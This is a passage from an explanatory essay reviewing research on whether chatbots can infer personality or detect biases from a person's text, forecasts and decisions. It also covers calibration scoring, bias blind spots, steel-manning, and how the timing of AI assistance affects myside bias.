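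It also helps if the chatbot can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the average correlation was 0.44 when researchers told the chatbot to draw out information about personality, and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Matšenas, Lello and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short guided chats and then fill in a 50-item questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. An existing chat history is closer to the natural conversation, since nobody steered it towards the user's personality.

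Special training can raise the correlations further. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) used the same interviews. With an ordinary prompt, a newer model's correlations were no higher than 0.16 for any trait. The researchers then fine-tuned another model by training it further on interviews paired with questionnaire scores, and tested it on people it had not been trained on. The correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but stayed slightly below zero for openness.

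Those high figures are based on about 100 people from a single split of the data. The interviews also came from five groups, including firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the questions varied between groups. The fine-tuned model may have done well partly by recognising the group and predicting its typical scores.

The table adds *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, which used Facebook posts. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of ranking two random people in the same order as their own answers do.

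| Text | Study | Correlation with self-report | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of Facebook posts | *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* | 0.18 to 0.31 | 56 to 60% |
| One interview, ordinary prompt | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | at most 0.25 | at most 58% |
| Fairly natural chat with a chatbot | *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* | 0.22 on average | 57% |
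| Chat meant to draw out personality | *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* | 0.44 on average | 65% |
| Twenty guided chats | Matšenas and colleagues | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62 to 70% |
| Two to three weeks of short diaries | Ringwald and colleagues | 0.42 on average | 64% |
| One interview, fine-tuned model | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | −0.14 to 0.72 | 46 to 76% |

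The closest test of the material the viral prompt uses, a person's chat history, comes from ETH Zurich. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. The model did better than chance in several cases, such as when predicting extraversion from conversations about relationships and personal reflection. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the model's best accuracy was 61%, that it did better with longer histories, and that it did poorly on conscientiousness. Random guessing would be right a third of the time if the three levels were equally common.

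A model can therefore extract some information about a writer from text. A correlation of 0.4 is useful for groups of people, but much less useful to one person who wants to know whether a description of her is right, because the model will rank two people in the wrong order more than a third of the time. She also can't rely on the model's stated confidence to tell whether it had enough text. 360info describes research in which ChatGPT-4 often expressed high confidence in personality estimates based on very little text.

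### Why agreement with self-report cannot validate a blind spot

All the correlations in the table use people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answer. That is reasonable for many purposes, but not for finding blind spots, because people leave those out when they describe themselves.

Suppose the manager rates her openness to objections at 5 out of 5, but colleagues who have worked with her for years would give her a 2. If a model reads her emails and also gives her a 2, researchers who compare that rating with her questionnaire will record a three-point error, whereas they would record a 5 as a perfect match. A model whose ratings had a correlation of 1 with questionnaire scores would only reproduce what people already say about themselves.

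Fine-tuning on self-reports makes this worse because it rewards the model for predicting how people describe themselves, even where they are mistaken. A model like the one that reached 0.72 might therefore be less likely to find a blind spot than one with a lower score.

A disagreement between the model and the user doesn't necessarily reveal a blind spot, because the model may be wrong. In the busy-week case, a chatbot might have told the participant that they were much more outgoing than they thought. That would have sounded like an insight, but the researchers attribute the difference to model error. When a model's ratings are only weakly related to people's ratings of themselves, model error probably accounts for many of the disagreements.

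Users' own judgments can't settle whether the results are accurate either. Participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated their scores from both the chats and the questionnaire at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy on every trait, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. They had always done the chats first, which may have affected their ratings. Still, Forer's students gave a similar rating to a description that wasn't based on them.

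People who know the user are a better source. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that who judges a person most accurately depends on the trait. People should be the best judges of their own traits that others can't easily observe, such as how anxious they are. Others should be better judges of traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, because people have strong motives to see themselves in a certain way. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire notes that these motives don't always make people too positive about themselves.

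According to Vazire's description of the results for the Association for Psychological Science, some people overrated themselves on traits such as intelligence and attractiveness and others underrated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. People close to them often rated them even more highly than they rated themselves, but still gave higher ratings to those who really were more intelligent or attractive.

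Other people also have an advantage in judging visible behaviour. The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances' ratings predicted how people later behaved in a laboratory better than people's own ratings did in nearly every comparison, including those for assertiveness and talkativeness.

Dismissing objections is visible and undesirable, so the manager's colleagues should be better judges of it than she is. We don't yet know whether a chatbot can match them. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a press release about the study by Wright and colleagues, says that AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but later says that the researchers did not test the AI against such ratings. Even if the first claim were true, it would show only that AI is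 good at predicting what people say about themselves, whereas friends are worth asking because they sometimes know better.

There is some evidence that models detect things self-reports miss. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, LLM scores of chatbot interviews had some ability to predict work-related outcomes beyond what self-reports predicted. In the diary study, Ringwald and colleagues found that model ratings and self-ratings were related to other measures in much the same way for most tendencies. The exceptions were antagonism, which includes hostility towards others, and a tendency towards excessive control. On Vazire's account, people should be poor judges of their own antagonism, so the models may have detected something that people don't admit. The models may also just have rated antagonism badly, and there is no way to tell without ratings from people who know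 the participants.

### Finding errors of reasoning in text

Traits are different from biases, since a highly conscientious person can still underestimate how long every task will take. Tests of whether chatbots can recognise biased reasoning are closer to what the manager wants, but they have mostly used invented cases.

Rządeczka, Sterna and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots prompts from imaginary patients who each displayed one of six biases, in *The Efficacy of Conversational AI in Rectifying the Theory-of-Mind and Autonomy Biases*. Some patients blamed other people's behaviour on their character but their own on circumstances, and others believed they could control chance events. Another felt guilty about neglecting an old tablet and wondered whether it was sad. Two cognitive scientists scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a clinical psychologist reviewed the scores. GPT-4 averaged 4.52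 and Gemini Pro 2.93. The two mental health chatbots generally scored lower than the general-purpose models.

These are old models, and current ones would probably do at least as well. But the score also counted empathy and useful advice, so it is not a detection rate. And the prompts made each bias fairly obvious. The manager's emails are harder, since a complaint that her colleagues resist change could be biased or fair.

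A more serious limitation is that every case contained a bias, so a chatbot that accused everyone of bias could have done well. How far to trust an accusation also depends on how often the chatbot makes it about people who don't have the bias, and on how common the bias is (its base rate).

Take a bias that affects 20% of people, and suppose that a chatbot flags 70% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't. These numbers are made up, but they describe a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart reasonably well. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

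| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the bias | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 380 flags, or 37%, are right. A flag raises the probability that a user has the bias from 20% to 37%, but a flagged user is still more likely not to have it. The 240 wrong flags come from the large group without the bias. If the chatbot flagged only 5% of that group, there would be 40 wrong flags, and 78% of all flags would be right.

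A second chatbot's opinion helps less than it seems to. If the second chatbot had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a flag from both would raise the probability to 58%. But the interview study found that models often make the same mistakes about a person, so the true figure would be lower. Asking the same chatbot again would add almost no information.

When a bias is very common, most flags are correct, but the user learns little from them because, as in the Barnum effect, they would be true of most people. If 80% of people have the bias, 90% of the same chatbot's flags will be correct, but a user could have assumed she had it before asking.

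The wording of a request can make the answer uninformative. "What is my biggest blind spot?" asks the chatbot to name one whether or not the text contains evidence of it. If the chatbot names the same bias for everyone, it is right only as often as that bias occurs, which is 20% of the time in the example. The manager would do better to name a particular bias, ask whether her plans contain evidence for or against it, and say that "not enough evidence" is an acceptable answer.

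### Checks that separate a real finding from a generic one

The easiest check, which Willison recommends, is to read the input before the reply. When he compared the praise with his few stored notes, he no longer found it convincing. With documents, the manager can ask for the passages behind each claim, including any that count against it, and look them up. A claim supported by only one passage, or none, is a guess.

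She can also test whether the claim is specific to her by mixing in profiles written for other people. Suppose ten managers each submit three years of plans, and a chatbot profiles each of them using the same prompt. Someone then removes names, job titles and project details, because these can give a profile away. Willison would have recognised his own by the mention of terminal utilities, even though the praise would have suited any programmer. Each manager then gets five profiles, one of them her own, and tries to pick it out. If they all guessed, about two of the ten would be right on average. Five or more would be right only about 3% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence that the profiles contain something individual.

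However, asking managers to pick out their own profiles has a weakness as a test of blind spots, because people will recognise descriptions that match how they already see themselves but may not recognise an accurate description of something they have never noticed. Colleagues should therefore try to match the profiles to the managers as well. If colleagues can identify a manager's profile and the manager cannot, the chatbot may have found a blind spot. If nobody can, the profile is probably generic.

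Colleagues can also judge individual claims. The manager could mix five statements from her own profile with five from other people's and ask several colleagues to rate anonymously how well each describes her, without telling them which ones the chatbot wrote about her. People who know the expected answer tend to find evidence for it. If her colleagues rate her own statements no higher than the borrowed ones, she has little reason to believe the profile.

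A finding should also hold in text the model was not given. The manager could submit her plans and emails from the first two years and ask for claims about habits that someone could count, for instance that she answers objections by commenting on the person who raised them. Somebody who doesn't know what the chatbot wrote then counts how often this happens in the third year, in her emails and another manager's. If it happens equally often in both, the claim may be true but isn't specific to her.

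None of these checks can show how often she was wrong to dismiss an objection. That requires knowing what happened afterwards, and forecasts scored against their outcomes are better data for this than essays or chats.

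## Looking for bias in a record of forecasts and decisions

When one of the manager's projects finishes two months late, she can reasonably blame bad luck. On average, a well-calibrated person misses one "90% sure" date in ten, and someone who is right only 80% of the time misses two, so one miss is weak evidence of which kind of forecaster she is. Over many forecasts, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, which makes a consistent bias easier to see.

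In Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, the psychologist Carey Morewedge points out that bias in hiring decisions is also hard to prove from a single case, but that a pattern can appear across many. His example is Amazon, which in 2015 tested software for screening job applicants, found that it favoured men's résumés, and soon dropped it. Morewedge blames bias in the managers' own hiring, and the article notes that women made up only 39% of Amazon's workforce that year. That share doesn't prove bias, because it also depends on who applied. Finding bias in decisions requires comparing cases that differ only in the feature suspected of causing it. Forecasts are easier to check because each one eventually turns out right or wrong.

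### Turning old documents into a scored record

To score her past forecasts, the manager needs a list of dated claims that could have proved wrong, such as a line in a March plan that testing would finish by June. She notes beside each claim how confident she was when she wrote it and whether it came true. She then groups the claims by confidence and calculates the share of each group that came true. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) scores AI forecasters the same way.

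Suppose her documents contain 100 claims at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points | ±18 points |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5 points | ±20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 14 points | ±12 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group, is 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 14 = 8 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. Seven of the 8 points come from the claims she was surest of. Knowing this is more useful than knowing she is overconfident in general, because she could leave her 60% claims alone and say "90%" less often.

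The manager's confidence ratings have to come from documents she wrote before she knew the outcome. If she tries to remember how sure she was, hindsight bias will affect her answer, as it did for the students who read about the Gurkha war. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes not knowing a fact from trying to imagine how one would have decided without it. The manager can keep the outcomes from a chatbot by having it list the claims in her old plans before she gives it any finish dates.

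An LLM can do most of the reading, including comparing each claim with later reports. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses one to judge whether a forecast matches what happened, because a program that looks for identical wording would treat "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as different answers. The manager's claims are harder to judge. If her team finished testing in June, found a fault and started again in August, someone has to decide what "finished" means, preferably before looking up any outcomes.

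Vague wording is a bigger problem, since people more often write "probably" in a plan than "70%". Suppose the manager wrote "probably" 40 times, meant about 70%, and was right 28 times. She was well calibrated, but if the chatbot reads the word as 90%, she will seem overconfident by 20 percentage points. The chatbot could more safely treat "probably" as its own group and tell her that 70% of the things she called probable happened, so that she can compare that with what she meant.

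The chatbot may also pick out only the memorable claims. A late project usually generates more emails than one that goes to plan, so a search for notable claims will find a disproportionate share of failures. Suppose she made 100 claims at 90% and 90 of them came true. If the chatbot lists all 10 failures but only 50 of the successes, her hit rate will appear to be 50 out of 60, or 83%. She can guard against this by asking for every claim of one kind, such as every deadline, and then reading a few plans herself to see how many claims the chatbot missed.

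LLMs sometimes invent evidence too. In *Listening Between the Lines* (2025), a model labeled how podcast passages framed their subject and picked out the key phrases. Some of those phrases weren't in the passages, and the researchers think the model made them up to justify a wrong label. When experts checked 600 passages, the model's accuracy ranged from 41% for one type of framing to 76% for another. Deadlines are easier to identify than framings, and newer models may make fewer such errors. Looking up the passage cited for each claim, as with a profile, would still catch invented passages.

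### How many claims it takes

Even a perfectly accurate list can be too short to measure bias reliably. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for a hit rate is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the hit rate and n is the number of claims. If someone says "90%" and is right 80% of the time, measuring her hit rate to within 10 points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 62 claims with known outcomes. With only 20 claims, the margin is about 18 points, so her true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 98%. A 5-point margin would take nearly 250 claims.

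A well-calibrated person can also look this bad through bad luck. Someone who really is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, but only about a 2% chance of getting 50 or fewer right out of 62, which is nearly the same hit rate.

In the table, only the 90% group shows a clear bias, because its gap is larger than its margin of error. The 5-point gap in the 75% group could easily be due to chance. Thirty claims are too few to rule out a substantial error in the 60% group, even though its result looks perfect.

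Dividing the record by topic makes false findings more likely. Suppose the manager is perfectly calibrated and has made 20 claims with 90% confidence on each of ten topics. The chance that she got 16 or fewer right on at least one topic is about 76%. If she asks a chatbot where she is overconfident, it will probably find such a topic, and it can write a convincing explanation for what was only bad luck. She should either choose the topic before looking at the results or test the finding on claims she hasn't given the chatbot.

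These calculations also assume that the claims are independent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) argues that people who get no feedback on outcomes can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Project deadlines often aren't independent, since one failed supplier can delay several. If the manager made five claims per project, and the outcomes within each project had a correlation of 0.3, her 62 claims would contain about as much information as 28 independent ones (62 / (1 + 4 × 0.3)).

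### What people learn from their scores

Psychologists have tested how much it helps to give people feedback from a scored record. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with three sessions, had the same pattern.

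People probably just learned to adjust their numbers. The training also helped modestly with several related tasks, but not with two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before the training, so they had little bias to correct.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The three-to-four-hour course combined videos with practice tests and feedback. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions, each comparing the populations of two cities. They also gave 20 ranges, each of which they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

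The analysts' ranges were too narrow at first, and the course improved them. But the analysts started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them even less confident. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence instead of improving their sense of when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it provides little evidence about lasting effects because most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing.

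The result also shows why a person's own record matters. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts, which were underconfident on the whole. A chatbot that warned those analysts about overconfidence, because most people are overconfident, would have made them even more underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel's review suggests that the form of the feedback matters too. Several studies found that people became better calibrated when they saw how their expected results compared with their actual ones. Giving people only the right answers had more mixed results, and in some studies it led them to overcorrect, or to become more overconfident because the answers seemed obvious afterwards. So the manager may learn more from seeing that her "90%" claims come true 76% of the time than from a list of late projects.

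An app can avoid the problems of extracting claims from old prose by asking the user for a probability each time. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* tested one on 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of its training, which took less than half an hour, modestly reduced the students' overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The researchers detected this by comparing groups of similar students. One student's 52 forecasts, spread over several confidence levels, would be too few to measure that student's bias well.

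### Which facts a person's decisions depend on

Many decisions can't be scored, because nobody finds out how the rejected option would have turned out. Researchers can instead work out which facts a person's decisions depend on. In the method described in *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), a judge rates many cases, each described by the same set of numbers, and a linear regression finds the weights for those numbers that best reproduce the ratings. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

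The manager could list 60 proposals she has rated, recording each one's budget and expected length, the proposer's past results, and whether the proposer had recently disagreed with her. If a regression shows that disagreement goes with lower ratings even after accounting for the other facts, she may be penalising people who object to her plans, which no single rejection could show. An LLM could extract the facts from the documents and write the regression code, though it could make the same extraction errors as with forecasts.

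By 1971, when Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this research, researchers had used linear models to describe how students weighed information in many different laboratory tasks. Later studies modelled loan officers, graduate admissions committees and US senators.

Goldberg tested the models on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, while the models' predictions correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from only a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologist.

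A model's accuracy in this study is 0.31, the product of how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46) and how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best formula (0.68). The psychologists didn't follow their own formulas consistently, which lowered their accuracy to 0.24 (0.31 times a consistency of 0.77). They gained about 0.05 from valid judgement that the formulas missed, bringing the total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. They lost slightly more through inconsistency than they gained from this extra insight.

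The models therefore do better by removing random error. A bias is systematic, so a model copies it. Goldberg quotes a warning that if judges share a misconception, their models will reproduce it. This makes a model a poor way to correct a bias, but its weights can help to find one because the bias is preserved in them.

However, a formula can predict someone's ratings without describing how she arrived at them, so Goldberg himself doubted that researchers should use such models to explain how clinicians think. If people who disagree with the manager also tend to propose riskier projects, and the data don't include risk, low ratings caused by risk will appear to be caused by disagreement. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that formulas with cruder weights can also outperform clinical intuition, so accurate predictions don't prove that the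 weights are right.

The speed of a decision also matters. *Automating Automaticity* reports that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, and may not reflect what people want on reflection. A pattern in the manager's hurried decisions still affects her staff, but it may come more from haste than from settled opinions. She could check by comparing these decisions with ones she took time over.

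### Seeing one's own decisions as an algorithm's

People can still explain away a pattern in their own decisions. Morewedge told Advanced Science News (*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, 2024) that summaries of people's decisions help them recognise bias, but that the wish to protect their self-image makes this harder. With Begüm Çeliktutan and Romain Cadario, he tested whether people recognise bias more readily when they think the decisions came from an algorithm.

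Their study, *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, consisted of nine experiments with more than 6,000 people in total. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing had a star rating and a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race might affect such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

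Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed an algorithm or another person had produced them. Still others saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices. Participants saw more bias in the ratings when they thought the source was an algorithm or someone else, even when the ratings were their own. Further experiments found the same for bias by gender, age and attractiveness, using profiles of drivers as well as hosts.

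Participants saw about as much bias in algorithms trained on their decisions as in other people's decisions, so they were not simply more suspicious of algorithms than of people. The difference between the bias they saw in the algorithms and in their own decisions didn't appear for reasonable influences such as star ratings, and it was largest among people with a strong bias blind spot. In *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge adds that it held among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group themselves. He explains it partly by extending Pronin's account of the bias blind spot, since people can't look inside an algorithm any more than they can look inside another person's mind. He also says people find bias in an algorithm less threatening than bias in themselves.

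The difference persisted when the researchers paid participants a bonus for matching the assessment of another person who had seen the same ratings. But that person could also be wrong, so the bonus didn't necessarily reward accuracy. When people give different answers about identical ratings, at least one answer must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The last experiment gives better evidence that seeing the bias was useful. Participants could correct the ratings they had just assessed, all of which were their own. Those who believed the ratings came from an algorithm made more corrections, so their final ratings were less biased. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) found something similar in hiring, where people changed more of an algorithm's ratings of job applicants when the algorithm was biased. But that algorithm had not learned from their own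 decisions, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they would recognise their own bias.

Çeliktutan and her colleagues had participants correct a set of existing ratings, but did not test whether people's later decisions improved, such as their ratings of new listings. Participants who thought they were fixing an algorithm might not have concluded that they needed to change anything in themselves. The researchers also told participants which bias to look for, whereas a chatbot reading the manager's decisions would first have to work out which one to look for.

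*Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) describes a tool that gathers a person's YouTube activity into a single map, simulates what an algorithm might infer from it, and shows how the patterns change over time. The tool is meant to help people reflect on what they watch. The researchers recommend that future studies follow users for longer.

A tool like this could also do harm if people treat its output as advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people who worked with a biased algorithm became more biased, and this effect was as large as the gain in accuracy among people who worked with an accurate one. Participants also thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one. If the manager trains a model on her past decisions, she should use it only to examine them, because its suggestions for new decisions could reinforce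 the bias she is trying to find.

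## Supplying the strongest opposing arguments

Some of the manager's opinions can't be scored against an outcome, as a predicted finish date can. For example, she thinks her team should work in the office four days a week, while several of her developers want two. People often ask a chatbot for the best case against opinions like this. If the chatbot's answer includes a relevant point the manager had never considered, she has found a gap in her thinking.

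The case has to be one that people on the other side would accept as their own. If the chatbot writes that her developers just like staying at home, she can easily dismiss the argument and may end up surer of her view than before. A distorted version of an opponent's argument is called a straw man, and the strongest version is called a "steel man". The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar standard for debate, which is to restate an opponent's view so well that they reply, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

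### Passing for someone on the other side

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this ability in Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass as human. In Caplan's version, libertarian readers would question the contestants for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a libertarian. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he could pass as a liberal more convincingly than the liberal economist Paul Krugman could pass as a libertarian.

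In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested how well people could imitate their opponents' arguments. They asked 600 people on opposite sides of three British debates (Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism) to write three arguments for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Other people then rated how much they agreed with each argument, without knowing which side its writer was on. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view agreed with it about as much as, or more than, they agreed with arguments written by their own side.

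The pass rate for imitations was about 54% on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. People who said they often discussed the topic with opponents were no more likely to pass. If the same is true of office policy, the manager may not know her developers' case even though she has often argued with them.

The pass mark depends on how highly people rate genuine arguments for their own side. Non-vegans rated genuine non-vegan arguments only 4.49 out of 7 on average, so a vegan's imitation could pass with a neutral rating. When Brand and colleagues counted an imitation as a pass only if non-vegans agreed with it, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

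People can also pass as members of the other party in a short written statement. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, with about half of them pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the pretenders and did no better than chance, even when judging statements from their own party. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

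A current LLM could probably pass a test this easy. Caplan's hour of questions would be harder, because a contestant has to answer follow-ups instead of repeating well-known slogans. No one seems to have published results for an LLM taking that version with real adherents as judges.

Even passing the test would not show that the case was the strongest available. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons an opponent might give, and deliberately did not ask for good ones. A typical argument can pass while a better but less familiar one fails. The test is good for catching straw men, but someone still has to judge how strong the arguments are.

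### What AI companies measure instead

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wants its models to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, but its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a score on an easier test. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for a Democratic health policy and another to argue for the Republican one. An AI grader judged whether the model had helped equally with both, with similar depth and evidence.

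| Model (2025) | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. The high scores suggest that most leading models were already willing to argue either side when asked. But the measure compares two replies with each other, so a model can score well by writing equally shallow cases for both sides. No Democrats or Republicans checked whether they would make these arguments themselves.

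Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. When it tried GPT-5 instead, the two models agreed on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% among people in a similar exercise. However, two graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one had not engaged with the request.

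The models often left out opposing views unless the user asked for them. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of its replies. Many of the requests were for one-sided writing, so the omissions were partly what users wanted. Still, the manager can't count on seeing her developers' case when she asks for help with a memo defending her own.

Other measures give different results. GPT-5 came fifth of six in Anthropic's comparison, but *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own testing found it less politically biased than any earlier OpenAI model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) examined replies to real users' political questions. An AI panel classified more of the replies as liberal than as conservative, by 12.5 to 23.5 percentage points for the models that the researchers compared with the original GPT answers.

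A model with this kind of lean may still argue the other side well. The Democrats and Republicans who fooled readers included committed partisans, who were as convincing as moderates. To find out whether an LLM can set its lean aside, researchers would have to show its arguments to people who hold the opposing view.

### Why it helps to think first and ask later

A good opposing case is useful only if it affects how the user reasons. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested whether an AI's effect on reasoning depends on when people get access to it. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had polluted the city's water. The company would help deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants read seven documents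 of varying relevance and reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, participants had a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The chatbot could answer questions about all seven documents.

The researchers counted the valid arguments for and against the offer in each essay. They measured myside bias, the habit of favouring arguments for one's own side, as the difference between the two counts. An essay with five arguments against the offer and one for it scores 4, and so does an essay with four against and none for. A lower score can therefore mean that the writer added opposing arguments, or just that they wrote fewer arguments for their own side.

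The total and the difference together show which of these happened. If every valid argument was either for or against the offer, the larger side has (total + difference) / 2 arguments and the smaller side has (total − difference) / 2. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from the averages for people who had 30 minutes.

| Access to the AI | Valid arguments | Myside bias score | Arguments on the larger side | Arguments on the smaller side |
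|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Last 10 minutes | 5.25 | 3.42 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| First 10 minutes | 4.56 | 3.79 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

People who got the AI late wrote as many arguments as those without it, but spread them more evenly. They gave about one argument each for the less favoured side, while the group without AI gave fewer than one for every two people. People who had the AI only at the start also had a lower average score than those without it, though the difference could be due to chance. They made fewer arguments for their own side and no more for the opposing side.

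Without AI, extra time did not make people more balanced. Those who had 30 minutes wrote about two more arguments than those who had 10, and nearly all of the extra arguments supported the side they already favoured. A late challenge could therefore still have helped considerably.

Zhi and colleagues think that using the AI first fixed people's attention on whatever it mentioned, even though most of them used it only to summarise or clarify the documents. People's behaviour fits this explanation. Those who had the AI throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 also added almost nothing to the first group's essays beyond arguments the AI had already given them, whereas people who started alone found about two more of their own. Someone who has already worked through the material can compare the AI's answer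 with what she knows.

The advantage of waiting depended on having enough time. With only 10 minutes in total, people who got the AI late had about three minutes to use it, and 38% of them made little or no use of it. Their essays averaged 1.86 for overall quality, compared with 3.80 for people who got it early.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for asking an AI to argue against you, because the researchers didn't tell anyone to do this. People who had 30 minutes and got the AI late most often used it for reassurance about arguments they had already made. Fifteen of these 48 people reduced their myside bias score while they had the AI. Eight of them had started with arguments only against the offer, and added an average of about two in its favour that the AI had mentioned. One had asked the AI whether to accept the offer, received a list of pros and cons, and copied several of the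 pros into the essay almost word for word.

The score can't show whether that person seriously weighed the pros or just included them. It also doesn't measure whether the decision was right. If the documents favoured rejecting the offer, a sound essay could be lopsided and get a high score for bias. People who got the AI late and people who never had it scored almost the same for overall essay quality, at 5.77 and 5.76. The AI made the first group's essays more balanced, but there is no evidence that it led them to a better decision.

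### Changing people's minds when there is no right answer

In studies described by Stanford (2025), Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to opposing policy positions when they believed an AI had presented them. Tormala attributes this to people's belief that an AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. Not all of those beliefs are true, so this openness could also lead people to accept a bad argument.

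In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used AI to oppose judgements that people had just made. The researchers gave 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two well-known moral problems. In the first, you can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants judged whether each act was appropriate, watched a video of ChatGPT writing a case for the opposite answer, read the case aloud, and then judged again.

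Across both age groups, 32% of people changed sides on the switch problem and 37% on the footbridge problem. Among the older adults alone, 39% and 41% did. The students changed sides less often, but the difference between the age groups could be due to chance. People who had found a problem difficult were more likely to change sides. People who had been less confident were also more likely to change sides, but only on the switch problem. General trust in AI and previous experience with chatbots made no clear difference.

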